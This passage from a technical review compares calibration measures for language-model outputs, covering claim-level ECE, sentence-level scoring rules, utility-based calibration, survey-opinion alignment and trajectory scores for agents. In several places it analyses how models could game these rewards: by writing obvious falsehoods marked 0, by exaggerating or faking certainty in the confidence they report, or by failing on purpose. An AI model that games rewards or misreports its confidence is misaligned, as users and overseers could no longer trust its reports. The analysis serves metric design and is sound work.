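A whole text can be scored by scoring each of its claims separately. The prediction is the confidence the text expresses in a claim, and the outcome is whether the claim is true. Band and colleagues tested their model this way by having it write biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, dropped the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also converted phrases such as "I believe" into probabilities, guided by a study of how people interpret them. Their model's ECE over all claims was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the model trained for correctness. GPT-4 without special instructions had an ECE of 0.282, although 72% of its claims were true, compared with 47% for their smaller model.

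Claim-level scores depend on which claims a text makes. If a text makes two difficult claims at a confidence of 0.9 and one is wrong, the ECE is 0.4. Adding eight safe claims at a confidence of 1, such as that the person had a career, lowers the ECE to 0.08, although the difficult claims are as badly calibrated as before. Band and colleagues found a similar effect on accuracy. 44% of the claims made by the model fine-tuned on merged paragraphs were true, compared with 40% for the model trained for correctness. They attribute this difference to the first model's less precise claims.

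Later work has put scoring rules on individual sentences. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A separate model checks the sentence against evidence and grades its factuality f from 0 to 1. With c as the stated number rescaled to the same range, the reward is based on the average over sentences of

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

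A program can use the numbers directly, without a reader. Zhang and colleagues report that their method is better calibrated than earlier methods on three sets of questions, and about twenty times as fast as methods that compare repeated samples.

However, a model can gain under this reward by writing obvious falsehoods and marking them 0, a problem that Band and colleagues avoid. Zhang and colleagues add rewards for informativeness and format, which should limit this. They also tested models on fixed texts, where a model supplies only the numbers and can't improve its score by choosing easier sentences. Another version of their method uses preference training on pairs of responses with identical sentences, where the preferred response has the checker's grades and the rejected one has random wrong grades. This gives the model little direct incentive to change what it writes.

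### Texts that are better or worse

A translation or summary is usually better or worse rather than true or false. Wang and Holmes (2025), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start from a similarity measure that gives the usefulness of one text when another is the correct one. The model picks its text by minimum Bayes risk decoding. The prediction is the text's expected utility under the model's own probabilities, and the outcome is the utility the text achieves when compared with a real reference. The model is calibrated in this sense if the two match on average among prompts with the same expected utility. The corresponding error is

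average of |a(s) − s|,

where s is the expected utility and a(s) is the average utility achieved on prompts where the model expected s. If utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the ordinary ECE. (The paper writes the formula in terms of risk, the negative of utility, but its rule for recognising overconfidence fits utility.)

Suppose the model writes a note telling a driver where to collect the parcel. A note with the right city has a utility of 1. Leeds and York are close together, so confusing them gives 0.5, and any other mistake gives 0. If the model's probabilities are 0.6 for Leeds, 0.3 for York and 0.1 for elsewhere, a note naming Leeds has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. The average utility over many parcels is also 0.75, so the error is zero. The sharpened model's probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which give an expected utility of 0.94.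 Its average utility is still 0.75, so its error is 0.19.

A model with the wrong probabilities can pass this test. If it gives Leeds 0.7, York 0.1 and Hull 0.2, it has York and Hull in the wrong order, but its expected and achieved utility are still both 0.75. The expected utility must also be calculated for the method the program uses to pick the text. If the driver gets a random sample from the honest model instead of the best note, both the expected and the achieved utility are 0.64.

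The method's main advantage is that it ignores differences that don't affect the user. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of an answer but can support it with many different facts. Its samples cite different facts, so few of them imply one another, and semantic entropy would be high. A utility that compares only the answers would correctly show no uncertainty. But the result depends on the quality of the similarity measure. If the measure counts shared words and the model's samples all differ in style from the references, the model will look overconfident even if it gets the content right.

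### Human opinions

For a survey question, the outcome is itself a distribution, the share of people who chose each option. The prediction is the model's distribution over the same options. Researchers can read it from the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, count how often each option appears in repeated samples, or ask the model to state the shares.

To compare the two distributions, they often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, give an illustration with a question about trust in doctors and nurses. The options run from "a lot" to "not at all". The human shares are 0.25, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.15, while the model gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 and 0. The running totals differ by 0.35, 0.05 and 0.15, so the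 distance is 0.55 steps. Dividing this by the three steps of the scale and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 82%. (The paper's printed formula subtracts before dividing.)

An alignment of 82% is lower than the 88% that splitting the probability evenly among the four options would score on this question. Small samples also lower the score, so five random draws from the true human shares would average only 85%.

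Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys about health, politics and values. They corrected the models' distributions with a regression, fitted to other questions, that relates a model's share for an option to the human share. The table gives average alignment for the five main models when the prompt described a demographic group.

| Source of the model's distribution | Before correction | After correction |
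|---|---|---|
| Shares stated by the model | 81.1% | 86.2% |
| Five samples | 64.0% | 84.7% |
| One answer to each of five paraphrases | 66.4% | 84.8% |

Describing the group in the prompt did not reliably help. The correction improved alignment in 95% of settings, by 16.3% on average, and one to ten human distributions could be enough to fit it. But alignment got worse for some groups. The regression's only input is the model's share for an option, not the question or the group, so it can't account for a particular group's distrust of doctors. Since an even split can score well, part of the gain may come from flattening distributions that were too concentrated.

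Fine-tuning can change the model's opinions question by question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on survey shares with the log score. The model scores best by reproducing the shares, as in ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Minimizing the expected Wasserstein distance to individual responses would instead lead the model to put all its probability on the median answer, because that expected distance is linear in the model's probabilities.

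On new questions from the same collection of US opinion polls, Jo's model had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.13, down from 0.22 before training. Fitting a single temperature to the training questions gave 0.17. Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Results improved for nearly every pair of topics, most of all when the two were related, such as politics and trust in institutions.

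Larger studies also find that such training carries over to new questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Compared with the best other methods, this reduced the Wasserstein distance by 32% to 46% on unseen topics and by 39% to 42% on a different family of surveys. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models did slightly worse on unseen questions than on unseen countries.

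Open-ended questions are harder. Jo trained the same small model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people answered to questions such as "Besides books, name something people read". The total variation distance on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67, and for a fifth of them the model produced none of the human answers. After this training, the model also often stopped its jokes before the punchline and cut off about a third of its short stories. Training on the opinion polls did not harm free-form writing but lowered scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions. Jo observed these side effects in only one small model and has not tested an explanation for them.

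### Agents' runs

An agent can state a confidence at every step, which may be the probability that the current step is right or the probability that the whole task will succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that calibration on steps does not imply calibration on runs, because errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose a task has two steps, and each is right 90% of the time. A confidence of 0.9 in each step is then calibrated, but how often both steps are right depends on how their errors are related. Both are right in 81% of runs if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do.

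Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore ask for the probability of eventual success at every step. Write Fₜ for the agent's stated probability at step t, and let Y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Their Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) is

TPS = Σₜ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y),

where S is a strictly proper score for yes/no events and the weights wₜ are positive and fixed in advance. By default the weights fall steadily, so a run of four steps has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

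We can prove that honesty is optimal by considering each step separately. Given everything that has happened so far, the run has some probability qₜ of succeeding, which is the share of successes we would see if the same agent continued from that point many times. The expected score for the step is highest only when the forecast Fₜ equals qₜ. Since every weight is positive, the expected total is highest only when the agent is honest at every step. The steps need not be independent, and an honest forecast may rise after a useful search and fall after a mistake.

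Other evaluations first reduce the confidences reported during a run to one number. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes the last, average or minimum confidence and then computes an ECE or Brier score. This can hide misreported confidence or even reward it. Raghu and colleagues give a two-step example, which could describe an agent tracing a parcel. The agent's chance of success is 0.5 before it phones the warehouse and either 0.7 or 0.3 afterwards, with equal probability. The table gives expected Brier losses (lower is better), with TPS at its default weights of ⅔ and ⅓.

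| Report at step 1; step 2 | Last | Average | Minimum | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5; 0.7 or 0.3 | **0.21** | 0.22 | 0.23 | **0.237** |
| Exaggerated later: 0.5; 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | **0.21** | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Certain at first: 1; 0.7 or 0.3 | **0.21** | 0.28 | **0.21** | 0.403 |

Under the average, the agent scores best by exaggerating its second report to offset the vaguer first one. Under the minimum, it scores best by claiming certainty at the start. Using only the last confidence leaves out the first report, although a user could most easily step in at that point. Only TPS scores the honest reports above all others.

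Gemma 4 31B mostly stated confidences of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00 on 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. Correcting them with a simple fitted curve changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved TPS, using the log score, by 5.67 nats. Much of that gain probably comes from runs that failed after a stated confidence of 1.00, which the log score penalises almost without limit. After the correction, the confidences scored only 0.008 better than always stating the overall success rate, so they contained little information about which runs would succeed.

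Runs that hit a step limit are also hard to score, because nobody learns whether they would have succeeded. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 145 of 308 usable runs hit the limit, and they were three times as long as the finished ones. Leaving them out would remove many of the harder tasks. The exact solution is to weight the two possible outcomes by the probability of success at the point where the run stopped, but estimating that probability requires many continuations. Raghu and colleagues also use a simpler version that counts unfinished runs as failures, which raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657. The higher score doesn't mean that the forecasts were better, because the simpler version rewards forecasts of success within the limit rather than eventual success.

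Like other proper scores, TPS measures more than calibration, and using it alone as a training reward would again give agents an incentive to fail on purpose. It is useful to also measure calibration error separately at different points in the run, as Lin and colleagues propose with TC-ECE. They tested it on four models in runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, an agent might always state 0.7 confidence and succeed in 80% of runs checked at step 5 but 60% of those checked at step 40. With equal numbers of each, the pooled ECE would be zero.

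### Why the error figures are not comparable

The table sets these measures beside those for short answers and lists.

| Kind of output | Outcome | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Whether the top answer is right | ECE | Depends on the grouping of answers and the definition of confidence |
| List of answers | Whether at least one is right | Set-level ECE | May assume that answers are independent |
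| Long text, through a reader | True answer to a later question | Log score or ECE of the reader's forecast | Depends on the reader and the questions |
| Long text, by claim | Whether each claim is true | Log score or ECE over claims | Easy or vague claims improve the result |
| Graded text | Similarity to a reference | Gap between expected and achieved utility | Depends on the similarity measure |
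| Opinion question | Survey shares | Wasserstein distance | An even split can score well |
| Agent's run | Eventual success or failure | TPS | Rewards predictable failure as well as calibration |

The same forecasts can produce a different error in each row. The sharpened parcel model gives Leeds 0.90 when the true frequency is 0.60, so its ECE for short answers is 0.30. If it writes out all three probabilities and a checker scores them as separate claims, the gaps are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, and the ECE is 0.20. For the driver's notes, the error was 0.19. TPS isn't a calibration error, since even an honest agent loses points when the outcome is uncertain. The model trained by Band and colleagues had an ECE of 0.266 on biographies and 0.108 on trivia, but it isn't necessarily worse calibrated on biographies, because the first figure averages over claims and the second over readers' answers to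 questions.
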